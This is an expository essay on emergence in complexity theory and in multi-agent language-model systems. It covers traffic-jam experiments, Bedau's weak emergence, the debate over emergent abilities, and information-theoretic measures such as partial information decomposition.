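# Emergence in complexity theory and in systems of many AI agents

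## What emergence means and which AI systems are in question

Emergence occurs when interactions between the parts of a system give the whole a property that none of the parts has. The idea began in philosophy and became central to complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts. Researchers now ask whether the idea applies to groups of AI programs that exchange messages, divide up work or trade with one another.

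A traffic jam is a useful first example because physicists have produced one on purpose. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) put between 10 and 40 cars of the same model on a flat circular track, 314 metres around, inside a baseball stadium in Nagoya. They asked the student drivers to drive safely at a target speed of 30 km/h. The track had no junctions, hills or narrow sections to slow them down. With 25 cars, traffic flowed smoothly. In a session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars formed. As cars left the front of the cluster and others joined the back, it travelled backwards around the track at about 20 km/h, although every car in it was either moving forwards or standing still.

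A component is a part that we treat as a unit, here a car with its driver. The components interact because each driver brakes and accelerates in response to the car ahead. The microstate is the full list of the components' states at one moment, which for 30 cars means 30 positions and 30 speeds. A macroscopic variable is a quantity computed from the whole system, such as the density of cars ρ, their average speed v, or the flow q, which is the number of cars that pass a point per minute. Coarse-graining means replacing the microstate with a few such variables.

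Coarse-graining is worth the loss of detail only if the few remaining variables still predict something, as they do here. Flow is density times speed, q = ρv. In smooth traffic, flow rises as density rises. In jammed traffic, the measurements scatter around a falling line, q = −c(ρ − d), where c is the speed at which the jam travels backwards and d is a fitted constant. Neither relation includes variables for individual cars. Tadaki and colleagues place the change from smooth to jammed traffic between 25 and 28 cars, or 0.08 to 0.09 cars per metre. With 28 to 30 cars, they saw both kinds of flow at the same density. Physicists call such a change a phase transition and the quantity that brings it about, here the density, a control parameter.

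One weakness in the evidence is that variation in speed did not grow with density on the first of the two days. The experimenters attributed this to extremely cautious driving and excluded that day's sessions, except the warm-up runs, from the rest of the analysis. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after the fact. The evidence is stronger because real expressways show the same pattern, with a critical density of about 25 cars per kilometre where free traffic runs at 120 km/h, which is three times the speed and roughly a third of the density in the experiment. If the explanation is right, the excluded day also shows that a change in how the components behave can remove a collective pattern at a density that would otherwise produce it.

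### From Mill to Anderson

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces the modern debate about emergence to John Stuart Mill, who held in 1843 that in living beings the influences of the elements do not simply add up. George Henry Lewes named the position in 1875, and C. D. Broad stated it most fully in 1925. Broad claimed that no one could deduce a whole's characteristic properties, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its components in isolation or in other wholes. He also held that the components and their arrangement completely determine those properties, so the same parts in the same arrangement always give the same result. Support for the view faded soon afterwards, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry began to connect levels that Broad had thought separate.

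The physicist Philip Anderson revived the idea of emergence in a form that scientists could use, in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that one could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. His main example was superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed about thirty years before they could explain it. *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) credits the essay with crystallising the idea of emergence and quotes its central claim, that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) welcomed a general science of complexity but feared that it might go the way of General Systems Theory, which he thought well-meant and premature. He thought the way to avoid this was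 to propose specific mechanisms that one can test, which is a fair standard for claims about AI agents too.

### Strong and weak emergence

Broad's claim is much stronger than anything complexity science needs, and philosophers now distinguish two senses of "emergence". In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when one could not deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He calls it weakly emergent when those truths are unexpected given the lower-level principles. What counts as unexpected depends on the observer, and the philosopher Mark Bedau offered a definition of weak emergence that avoids this dependence.

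In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system with a rule that fixes how the state of each part changes, usually in response to nearby parts. Bedau calls a macroscopic state of the system weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation". Simulation here means applying the rule step after step and seeing what happens. The external conditions include the starting state, whatever enters from outside and, if the rule involves chance, the outcome of each chance event.

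Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. When the rule runs, a pattern of five live cells called the R pentomino throws off debris in all directions. Nobody knows of a formula that predicts whether it grows for ever, so one has to run the rule. Bedau reports in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that the pattern settles down after 1,103 steps within a region of 51 by 109 cells. If the rule instead made every cell alive at the next step whatever its neighbours do, one could answer the same question without a simulation. A property is also not emergent just because the whole has it and the parts lack it. A circle has a shape that its points lack, but Bedau calls this kind of property merely resultant because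 it follows at once from the points' equal distance to a centre.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* records the objection that "cannot be derived except by simulation" seems to describe what people can work out rather than the system itself. Bedau answers that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. This holds where no short cut exists, but that is hard to prove, and for the R pentomino Bedau claims only that nobody knows of one. His later paper allows for degrees. A property that someone could in principle derive by a short cut, but that people must in practice simulate, is emergent in a slightly weaker sense. This practical version is probably the most that anyone can establish for a system as untidy as a group of AI agents.

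The scientific debate about AI concerns weak emergence. The behaviour of a group of AI agents follows from their programs, the text they receive and the random draws language models use to select words, which Bedau's scheme counts among the external conditions. Strong emergence would require new causal powers that the parts and their interactions do not supply. Its defenders most often point to consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Brian McLaughlin's statement that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for such powers. Even in weak emergence, Bedau notes, when each part responds to its neighbours, knowing how it behaves alone or in simple settings is not enough to predict how it will behave in more complicated ones. For AI, this would mean that safety tests on single agents could miss what the same agents do together.

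### The "emergent abilities" of single models

Much of the AI literature uses the word differently. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word from a huge amount of text. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and it could not have been predicted from the trend among the smaller ones. "Large Language Models and Emergence" (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a well-known example, the addition of three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

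Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps depend on the scoring method. In an invented example, an answer has four digits and counts as correct only if all four are right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, its score is p⁴. If p is 32% for the small model, 53% for the middle one and 95% for the large one, the scores are about 1%, 8% and 81%. Accuracy per digit rises without a sudden jump, but the all-or-nothing score jumps between the middle and large models. Krakauer and colleagues add that other studies have questioned how far this explanation extends, so the dispute over particular abilities remains open.

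The dispute over whether test scores rise abruptly as models get larger is not about weak emergence. Wei and colleagues compare separate models of different sizes, whereas weak emergence concerns what the interactions among one system's components produce. It doesn't have to be abrupt. Krakauer and colleagues point out that fluid dynamics is a new and simpler description of many molecules whether or not anything changes suddenly. In a group of agents, each component is already a complete model with fixed abilities, and the question is whether the group does something that one could not infer from its members. Whether single models' scores rise steeply or smoothly with size doesn't answer that question.

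### Agents and the systems they form

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions or messages. The program runs in a loop. In each round, it assembles a text containing the agent's instructions, some record of what has happened so far and any new messages, and the model continues the text. The program treats the continuation as a decision, for example to search the web, run code or write to another agent. It carries out the decision and adds the result to the text for the next round. Many agents also keep notes that outlast a single task. The model itself usually stays the same, so an agent's behaviour changes from one hour to the next mostly because of what it has read.

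A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose outputs affect one another's inputs. Its microstate includes what each agent currently has in view, each agent's stored notes, messages in transit, and any files or prices the agents share. Coarse-graining reduces this microstate to a summary, such as the share of agents that hold a given opinion or the total number of errors.

Such systems differ in how their agents are coordinated. In a fixed pipeline, a programmer sets the order of work in advance and the agents cannot change it. For example, one agent drafts a report, a second checks the figures and a third formats it. In a system with an orchestrator and sub-agents, the orchestrator breaks up the task, hands out the pieces and assembles the results. The division of labour can change each time, but the orchestrator still directs the other agents. In a population of peers, nobody assigns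 the work. The designer chooses which agents can communicate and what each one starts with, and any common course of action has to come from their exchanges. Independent agents that meet in a market or on a platform don't have a common designer. Different owners give them different goals, often without knowing which other agents are present, and the platform's operator sets only the rules of access and exchange.

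The differences matter mainly because of feedback. In a pipeline that runs once, an early mistake can spoil every later step, but an observer can trace the damage from one step to the next. Among peers or traders, an agent's message can pass through many others and return to it altered, much as braking passes from car to car around a closed track. In theory, weak emergence should therefore arise more readily in a population or a market than in a pipeline, though a badly designed pipeline may still be more dangerous.

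Language models also make Bedau's test too easy to pass. Usually nobody can predict what even one agent will write without running it, so having to run a group to predict its behaviour shows little about the group. It is more useful to treat the agent as the unit, measure how it responds alone, and check whether the group's behaviour follows simply from those measurements.

Training also makes emergence harder to identify. Krakauer and colleagues contrast the emergence of physics, where simple parts give rise to complex structure, with that of systems which have absorbed structure from a complex environment. They argue that outward behaviour is not enough to establish emergence in the second kind of system, and that one must also identify the local mechanism producing that behaviour. They are writing about single models, but the point also applies to groups of agents. Language models are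 trained on a great deal of text about human conventions, markets and panics, so if a group of agents develops a convention, it may have come from their interactions or from what each agent learned in training.

No single method covers all of this. Conceptual argument can settle what would count as emergence and whether the usual criteria are consistent, but it cannot show that any actual system meets them. Formal measures use a record of behaviour to test whether the whole carries information that the parts do not carry separately, and the result depends on which variables the researcher chose to record. With simple models and robots, the experimenter knows every rule and can determine which interactions are sufficient for a collective pattern. Finding out whether language-model agents follow rules of that sort requires experiments on groups of them. These experiments can compare the same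 agents alone and together, or change one condition at a time, but they usually use tasks far simpler than real work. Observation of long-running and deployed systems shows whether collective effects occur outside the laboratory and how large they are, though an observer can seldom rerun events with one agent removed. Expert reviews add no new observations, but they show what informed people infer from the other evidence and where those people disagree.

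## The four markers and whether they define emergence

Complexity theorists usually associate four markers with emergence: nonlinearity, self-organisation, adaptation and decentralisation. These could serve as a checklist for emergence in groups of AI agents only if they defined it. Each marker would have to be necessary, so that no system without it had an emergent property, and the four together would have to be sufficient, so that every system with all four had one. Conceptual argument can test this definition, because a single clear counterexample would show that a marker isn't necessary or that the four aren't sufficient.

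Researchers disagree about whether emergence needs a precise definition. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland (2006), a computer scientist who did much to found that field, doubted that it needs one, since biology advances quickly without a sharp definition of life or of species. De Wolf and Holvoet (2005) took the opposite view in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*. Writing for engineers, they complained that much of the literature treats the two terms in their title as synonyms. They seem to be right about AI agents. A biologist can study a frog without defining life, but someone who calls a group of agents emergent is usually drawing a conclusion from the word, such as that tests on single agents will not predict what the group does.

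De Wolf and Holvoet say that a system exhibits emergence when coherent properties or patterns of the whole arise over time from interactions between the parts and are novel with respect to those parts. By "novel" they mean that no part contains an explicit representation of the global behaviour. Their definition is looser than Bedau's because it does not require that the property be derivable only by simulation. A few cases below count as emergent under one definition but not the other.

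### Nonlinearity

A system is linear if its response to two influences together is the sum of its responses to each, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Otherwise it is nonlinear. Suppose that ten AI agents read the same message board, and that each repeats a rumour once it has seen two other agents post it. If one agent starts the rumour, nobody else repeats it, but if two agents start it, the other eight join in. A linear system would have two posters in the second case, one for each agent that started the rumour, but this system has ten.

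Nonlinearity can produce system-level patterns through feedback. Positive feedback amplifies a change. De Wolf and Holvoet describe an initial change triggering further change in the same direction until many components have aligned with it and no more are left to join. They argue that an adaptive system also needs negative feedback, which damps change, because without it the system could not switch to another alignment when circumstances change. On the message board, a moderating agent that deleted posts faster as they became more popular would provide negative feedback.

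Holland uses the term "lever points" for places in a system where a small input causes a lasting change, as a small dose of vaccine does in the immune system. He reports that every complex adaptive system studied carefully has lever points, but that there is no theory for finding them. If groups of AI agents have them too, a small edit to one agent's instructions could change what the whole group does, and the designer would probably discover this by accident.

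*Emergence is coupled to scope, not level* (Ryan, 2006) argues that emergence requires nonlinearity, because a sum or an average is the same however the parts are arranged and so cannot capture anything that depends on their organisation. This is true of plain sums and averages, but some linear systems do depend on how their parts are arranged. In a row of unequal weights joined by ideal springs, the forces are linear, yet swapping two weights changes how the row vibrates. The row can also carry a wave, which no single weight can do.

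Bedau's definition gives a better argument for the same conclusion. If the state at the next step is always a fixed matrix A times the present state, the state after t steps is Aᵗ times the starting state. Squaring A ten times gives A¹⁰²⁴, so ten multiplications replace 1,024 steps of simulation. A linear system of this kind always has such a shortcut, so it cannot be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. De Wolf and Holvoet's definition might count the wave as emergent. They associate nonlinearity with the combination of emergence and self-organisation, not with emergence alone.

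Nonlinearity is not sufficient for emergence. The rumour example is nonlinear, but its outcome is obvious from the rule. Nonlinearity also does little to distinguish one group of language-model agents from another, because neural networks are nonlinear by construction, so even a single agent answering a single question has this marker.

### Self-organisation

The term "self-organisation" seems to date from a 1947 paper by the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who applied it to systems that change their own organisation rather than having it changed from outside. De Wolf and Holvoet define it as a process in which a system acquires and maintains structure without external control. The system may take in data from outside, but not instructions about what to do next. In their example, a computer organises itself if it finds and configures the driver for a newly connected device, but not if the user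 has to install the driver.

This makes the verdict depend on where one draws the system's boundary, which is unusually hard to do for language-model agents. They receive both instructions and data as text, so a sentence in an uploaded document can act as an instruction. Designers also write each agent's starting instructions. If those tell every agent to split up the work and avoid duplication, the resulting division of labour comes at least partly from the designers.

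Order can arise from within a system through symmetry breaking, in which the rules treat several outcomes alike but the system ends up in one of them. Krakauer and colleagues list Turing patterns as a natural example. In these, one substance activates its own production and that of a second substance, which inhibits the first and spreads faster. Where there is slightly more activator by chance, the excess grows while the inhibitor suppresses growth nearby, so an almost uniform medium develops stripes or spirals. The rules do not fix where each stripe will lie. Similarly, a group of identical AI agents might settle on one of two equally good date formats because a few of them happened to use it early. If neither the agents nor the rules of exchange favour a format, each should become the common one in about half of all runs.

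De Wolf and Holvoet argue that self-organisation can occur without emergence. They describe multi-agent systems in which every agent has a model of the global behaviour the group is to achieve. The agents organise themselves without outside help, but the order is not novel because each agent held a description of it from the start. A group that elects a controller, and elects another when circumstances change, is a similar case. Self-organisation does not require decentralisation either. PosoMAS's *Concept* reports that Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues (2005) use the term "weak self-organisation" for cases where a central component inside the system creates the structure. A team in which an orchestrating agent assigns the work would qualify.

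De Wolf and Holvoet give two examples of emergence without self-organisation, and the first is weak. They say that a gas's volume results from attraction and repulsion between its particles, but a gas in a closed box simply has the volume of the box. Temperature would be a better example, because no single molecule has a temperature and a gas at a steady temperature is not gaining any order. But the temperature of a simple gas is proportional to the average energy of its molecules' motion, and Ryan denies that averages can be emergent. Bedau would probably call temperature resultant too. The second example is more convincing. In a chaotic system, interactions between the parts can keep the whole switching among many behaviours without ever settling into a structure. One generally has to compute such behaviour step by step, so it meets Bedau's test even though nothing has organised itself.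 Self-organisation is therefore not necessary for emergence.

### Adaptation

Adaptation, which is central to Holland's work, means that the components, or the whole, change their behaviour in response to experience. Holland defines complex adaptive systems as systems with large numbers of components that interact and adapt or learn, and he calls the components agents whether they are cells, traders or species. He gives such systems four features. First, the agents send and receive signals simultaneously. Second, their actions depend on the signals they receive. Third, each agent can recombine groups of its rules as building blocks in new situations. Fourth, the agents change over time, usually in ways that improve their performance.

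Improvement is difficult because information about performance is scarce. A chess player learns at the end that the game is lost, but not which of forty moves lost it. Holland calls this the credit assignment problem, and his computer models solve it with a kind of market. Each agent consists of many rules of the form "if this signal is present, send that one". Every rule has a strength, and rules whose conditions are met use it to bid for the right to send their signals. The winners transfer their bids to the rules whose signals met those conditions, and a rule that triggers a rewarded action gains strength directly. Over many rounds, strength passes back along the chain to the rules behind the early moves that made success possible, although each rule transfers strength only to the rules immediately before it. The model then replaces weak rules with new ones made by recombining strong ones.

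Adaptation can produce a system-level property when several components adapt to one another. In an ecosystem, faster foxes favour faster hares, which favour faster foxes, so what each species must adapt to keeps changing. Holland concludes that agents in such systems rarely reach equilibrium and that the behaviour of the whole is not the sum of the behaviour of the parts. In an AI version, one agent might write reports and another check them. The writer keeps notes on what the checker objects to, and the checker keeps notes on what the writer tends to get wrong. After some weeks, the reports could be very good at passing that checker but no better for anyone else, although neither agent had that aim.

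Most language-model agents adapt less thoroughly than Holland's do, because the model stays fixed and only the notes and messages change. They also face a severe credit assignment problem. After a failed project, a group may have one bad result and several hundred messages that could have caused it. If an agent blames the wrong message in its notes, it will mislead whoever reads them next.

Adaptation is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. The cells in the Game of Life always follow the same rule, yet the game is Bedau's standard case of weak emergence. A hundred spam filters that learn from a hundred separate inboxes all adapt, but the total number of messages they catch is just the sum of what each one catches. Holland (1993) writes that complex adaptive systems give rise to emergent behaviour "in all cases", but he includes interaction in the definition. His examples are economies,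 ecosystems, immune systems and the central nervous system, which people study because their collective behaviour is interesting, so "in all cases" is a weaker claim than it sounds.

### Decentralisation

In a decentralised system, no single component directs the others or holds the information needed to do so. Holland wrote in 1995 that complex adaptive systems stay coherent under change "without central direction" (quoted in Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Hidden order*, 2014). In a living cell, for example, proteins act as signals that switch one another on and off in cascades and cycles. Their activity has to be tightly coordinated for the cell to function, yet no protein contains a plan of the cell. Each component acts on local information, meaning whatever reaches it, so a pattern can spread through the whole system without any component being in a position to detect it. Similarly, five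 AI agents might edit the same software while each reads only the files it is working on.

De Wolf and Holvoet regard decentralised control as a requirement for emergence. They argue that a component can direct the whole only if it has a representation of the global behaviour, such as a plan, and in that case the behaviour is not novel. This is correct for the behaviour in the plan, but not for side effects, which a controller can cause without representing them.

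Suppose an orchestrating agent tells one sub-agent to delete every file missing from an index, and another to rebuild the index by emptying and refilling it. Each does its job correctly when it works alone. If they run at the same time and the first agent finds the index empty, it deletes every file. The system is centrally directed, yet it fails in a way that neither sub-agent does in isolation. A careful engineer could foresee this failure on paper with two agents, so it is at most a marginal case of weak emergence. With fifty agents working at varying speeds on shared files, it may be impossible to predict such a coincidence of timing without running the system. Removing either agent here would prevent the failure, so De Wolf and Holvoet could object that the patterns they have in mind survive the loss of any one part, as a traffic jam survives when cars leave it. Bedau's definition does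 not require this, and the requirement hardly matters for safety, because both agents were in fact present when the failure occurred.

Decentralisation is also not sufficient for emergence. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. No voter directs the others, and the group is far more reliable than any member. Majority voting is also nonlinear, since one vote can change the result or make no difference. Yet the 98% follows from the number of voters and their individual accuracy by a standard formula. De Wolf and Holvoet say that parallel activity without interaction is not enough for emergence, and Ryan holds that independent components cannot give rise to emergent properties.

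### A failure that follows from the parts alone

The same reasoning applies to failures, where people are quicker to suspect something mysterious. Take a pipeline of ten steps in which each step succeeds 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and the job fails if any step fails. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If a system has ten steps that must all succeed, and each independently fails 5% of the time, the system fails about 40% of the time. No single step has a 40% failure rate, and someone who had tested the steps one at a time might be surprised by it. But the rate follows from those facts alone, so it is resultant in Bedau's sense, like the shape of a circle. It can also be reduced in an ordinary way, by making each step more reliable. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the system succeeds about 90% of the time.

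The calculation is most useful as a baseline. If a real pipeline with these parts succeeds 75% of the time, its steps are not independent, but this alone does not show emergence. If all ten agents are copies of one model, they may fail on the same difficult jobs, which leaves more jobs with no failures at all. The pipeline would succeed 95% of the time if all ten failed on exactly the same jobs, and 50% of the time if no two ever failed on the same job. As long as each step stays 95% reliable, the pipeline's success rate must fall within that range, however the steps depend on each other. A success rate of 30% would therefore be a reason to study the interactions, because it would mean that at least some steps had become less reliable in the pipeline than they were in testing, perhaps because earlier steps were passing them inputs that the testers never tried.

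### What the markers leave out

Of the four markers, only nonlinearity is plausibly necessary for emergence, and it is so common that requiring it excludes almost nothing. Even all four together are not sufficient, because they describe whole systems, whereas emergence belongs to particular properties of a system. A group of agents could be nonlinear, self-organising, adaptive and decentralised, and its total electricity use would still be the sum of what each agent uses. A list of the system's general features therefore cannot show which of its properties are emergent, like a traffic jam, and which are simple totals, like electricity use.

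Complexity is similarly hard to define. In *What is a complex system?*, Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) reviewed the features that scientists most often associate with complex systems. They argued that some are neither necessary nor sufficient for complexity and that others are too vague or confused to be useful for analysis. They proposed conditions that they consider necessary, but allowed that these may not be jointly sufficient.

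The markers are still useful hints about where to look for emergence. Strong feedback, chance differences that grow, agents that adjust to one another, and information that no agent has in full can all make interactions matter. But one still has to check whether interactions do matter for a specific property.

### The objection that AI agents already contain the pattern

A definition of emergence that works for molecules and birds might not apply to language models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats emergence and self-organisation in groups of these models as claims that students should learn to evaluate critically. Krakauer and colleagues give the main reason for caution.

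"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" calls emergence "knowledge-out" when it comes from simple, nearly identical parts, such as the molecules of a fluid, and "knowledge-in" when the system has absorbed structure from its environment, as brains, economies and language models have. In knowledge-out systems, structure arises from the interactions of the parts without being supplied from outside. Knowledge-in systems have no obvious structure of this kind.

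For either kind, the minimum they ask for is a coarse-grained description that still predicts what the system will do. Beyond that, they say the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

- Scaling: adding more components of the same general sort produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation calls for a new description.
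- Compression: the system forms condensed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: the system discovers a small internal "alphabet" in which it can encode regularities.
- Generalisation: abilities that arose from one task help with different tasks.

The first two conditions apply to a group of agents with little adjustment, since an experimenter can add agents or vary how strongly they influence one another. The other three concern what happens inside a model, and the nearest equivalent for a group would be something like a shared shorthand that the agents developed and now rely on. The phrase "at least some" also makes the standard rather loose, because two researchers could apply the list to the same group and reach opposite conclusions.

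Krakauer and colleagues see a further complication in engineered systems, all of which let their users ignore microscopic detail. People rarely call these systems emergent, because engineers designed or trained them to produce a target behaviour at the level of the whole. A quartz crystal, by contrast, produces a voltage under pressure because of how its atoms are bonded, and nobody designed, trained or selected it to do so. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a global property emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed it into the system. They add that claims of emergence in language models become weaker the more information about the world language contains.

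For agents that are themselves trained models, this removes surprise as evidence. As far as anyone knows, a bird also has only rules for responding to its neighbours and no picture of the flock, whereas a language model has read descriptions of conventions, markets and crowds as wholes. The model may therefore already represent the pattern that the group goes on to produce, which De Wolf and Holvoet's requirement of novelty rules out.

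The objection does not show that emergence among such agents is impossible. Krakauer and colleagues say that knowledge-in systems can be emergent, and their examples include flocks and the chemical trails of insects, both produced by animals with a long evolutionary history. Groups of AI agents also don't fit neatly into the division between knowledge-in and knowledge-out systems. According to Krakauer and colleagues, adaptation changes each component of a knowledge-in system individually. But a hundred copies of one model have identical parameters and differ only in what they have read since they started, so they are as uniform as the parts of a knowledge-out system and contain as much absorbed knowledge as the parts of any knowledge-in system.

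A defender of the transfer can begin with the choice of unit. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) propose groups of language-model agents as a new medium for artificial life, the field that tries to grow lifelike behaviour from the bottom up. They compare agents to the cells of an organism. A cell is very complicated inside, but at the level of the organism one can ignore most of that and study how cells interact. The analogy shows that a whole can have a simple description even when its parts are complicated, but it doesn't establish that agents have such a description, which biologists had to do for cells by experiment. Najarro and colleagues also concede that the norms and roles in these groups form on the basis of what the models absorbed in training, which is much of the objection.

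A better reply is that developers have mostly trained language models to produce good responses one at a time. If a thousand copies then form factions, nobody was aiming for them, and in that respect the factions are more like the voltage in quartz than the answer on a calculator. This reply fails for agents that developers have trained together to achieve a group result, and it does not help where a model simply acts out a group pattern it has read about.

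Experiments can address part of that remaining worry. Najarro and colleagues require that an emergent result survive changes to incidental details of the set-up, and they recommend altering the interactions to find which conditions produce it. They also point out that the agents' messages are in ordinary language, so researchers can read them and ask the agents for their reasons. Altering the interactions is more reliable, because an agent's stated reasons are only more text from the same model and may not describe what caused its behaviour.

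Such an experiment uses the same model throughout, so training is the same in every condition. If the group's behaviour changes when the experimenter changes only which agents can read one another's messages, training alone cannot explain the change. Each agent must also receive the same description of its situation in every condition, because telling agents that they belong to a crowd might alter their behaviour before they exchange any messages.

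## Formal tests for emergence

An experimenter who changes which agents can read one another's messages must still judge whether the group does something that no one could infer from its members. Several researchers have tried to turn that judgement into a calculation. Their tests use a record of what each component did over time to measure how much information the components carry separately and how much they carry only in combination.

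Information has a technical meaning here. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a yes-or-no event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with one chance in four has 0.811 bits, and a certain event has none. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose two agents each answer yes half the time. If their answers always match, their mutual information is 1 bit. If the answers match 90% of the time it is 0.53 bits, and if they match only as often as chance would produce, it is zero.

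Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, whereas ordinary correlation can miss a relationship that doesn't steadily rise or fall (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*). But mutual information does not show that one agent influenced another. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, interpret it as evidence for a statistical model in which two variables are linked, without assuming that either sends anything to the other. Two agents that read the same news will have mutual information even if they never exchange a message.

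### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mutual information can also measure how much two sources together reveal about a target, but not how that information is spread between them. Liardi and colleagues give the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Neither letter reveals the message alone. If both letters instead contain the same message in plain text, either is enough. The total information is the same in each case, because a reader with both letters learns the whole message.

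Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition to separate such cases. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, it splits the total into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn.

Redundancy (Red) is information about the target that each source carries. Unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) is available from one source but not the other. Synergy (Syn) is information available only from the two together. Mediano and colleagues compare the sources to a person's eyes. Colour is redundant because it remains when either eye closes, and the depth that comes from combining two views is synergistic.

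Mutual information supplies only three equations for these four unknowns: the one above, I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁, and I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂. One therefore needs a separate rule for one of the parts. A common choice is the minimum-mutual-information rule, which sets redundancy equal to the information from the less informative source:

Red = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}.

The table applies this rule to four small systems. Each source is a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two bits are independent except in the row for the copied bit.

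| Target Y | From each source alone | From both | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or: 1 if the bits differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copied bit: both sources equal Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND: 1 only if both bits are 1 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The pair: Y lists both bits | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the target is the exclusive-or of two bits, learning one bit leaves the target as uncertain as before, but learning both determines it, so the whole bit of information is synergy. If the two sources are instead copies of the same bit, the second adds no information to the first.

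The AND function produces both redundancy and synergy. Suppose a system publishes a report only if two reviewing agents both approve it, and each independently approves half of all reports. A report then has a one in four chance of publication, which is 0.811 bits of uncertainty. If the first reviewer rejects the report, it will not be published, so no uncertainty remains. If the first reviewer approves it, publication depends on the second reviewer, who approves half the time, so 1 bit remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so each reviewer's decision provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The rule counts those 0.311 bits as redundant and the other 0.5 bits as synergy. The reviewers never communicate, so synergy about an outcome does not by itself show that the sources interacted.

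The rule looks wrong in the last row. Each source reveals a different half of the target, so one would expect 1 bit of unique information from each, with no redundancy or synergy. The rule gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy because it compares only the amounts of information, not their content. Liardi and colleagues report that critics raised this case against Williams and Beer's original measure of redundancy, which also gives 1 bit of redundancy.

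An error of this kind carries over into the estimate of synergy. Rearranging the three equations gives

Syn = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + Red,

so a rule that overstates redundancy by some amount overstates synergy by the same amount. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, describes the minimum rule as one that overestimates redundancy and so makes estimates of synergy more conservative. For two sources and a single target, the equations imply the opposite.

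### Three tests on a record of behaviour

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They complain that AI researchers use "synergy" for several different things, so nobody can compare or properly dispute their claims. They set out three tests, based on a theory that Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) developed from partial information decomposition in *Reconciling emergences*. In each test, the sources are present states and the target lies a chosen time ℓ in the future.

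Emergence capacity measures whether a system could have any emergent property. For each pair of components, the researcher calculates the synergy, using their present states as the two sources and their joint future state as the target. The group's score is the median over all pairs. The researcher does not have to guess which property of the whole might be emergent. However, the method covers only pairs, so it misses information available only from three or more components together.

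The unique-information criterion concerns a specific macroscopic variable V, such as a group's average opinion. V counts as emergent if

Un(V_t; X_{t+ℓ} | X_t) > 0,

where X_t lists the states of all the components at time t. This may look impossible, since one computes V from those states and it cannot contain anything that the complete list lacks. But "unique" here means that no component has the information on its own. In a stricter version, no group of up to k components has it either. Riedl and Rosas call this the most rigorous way to identify an emergent property, and also a demanding one, because it requires full statistics of how the components behave jointly.

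The practical score Ψ needs much less data. It subtracts the information that each part carries about the whole's future from the information that the whole carries about its own future:

Ψ(V) = I(V_t; V_{t+ℓ}) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,t; V_{t+ℓ}).

Rosas and colleagues prove that, for any redundancy rule in a broad class, a positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence as they define it, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive.

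Their simplest example concerns parity, meaning whether a row of bits has an even or odd number of 1s. It starts with ten random bits, and each step replaces them with a row drawn at random from all ten-bit rows of the same parity. The current parity fully determines the next, so it provides 1 bit of information about it. No single bit helps predict the next parity, and neither do any nine together, because the rest could still make the total even or odd. So Ψ = 1 − 0 = 1. If the rule preserved parity only 90% of the time, Ψ would be 0.53.

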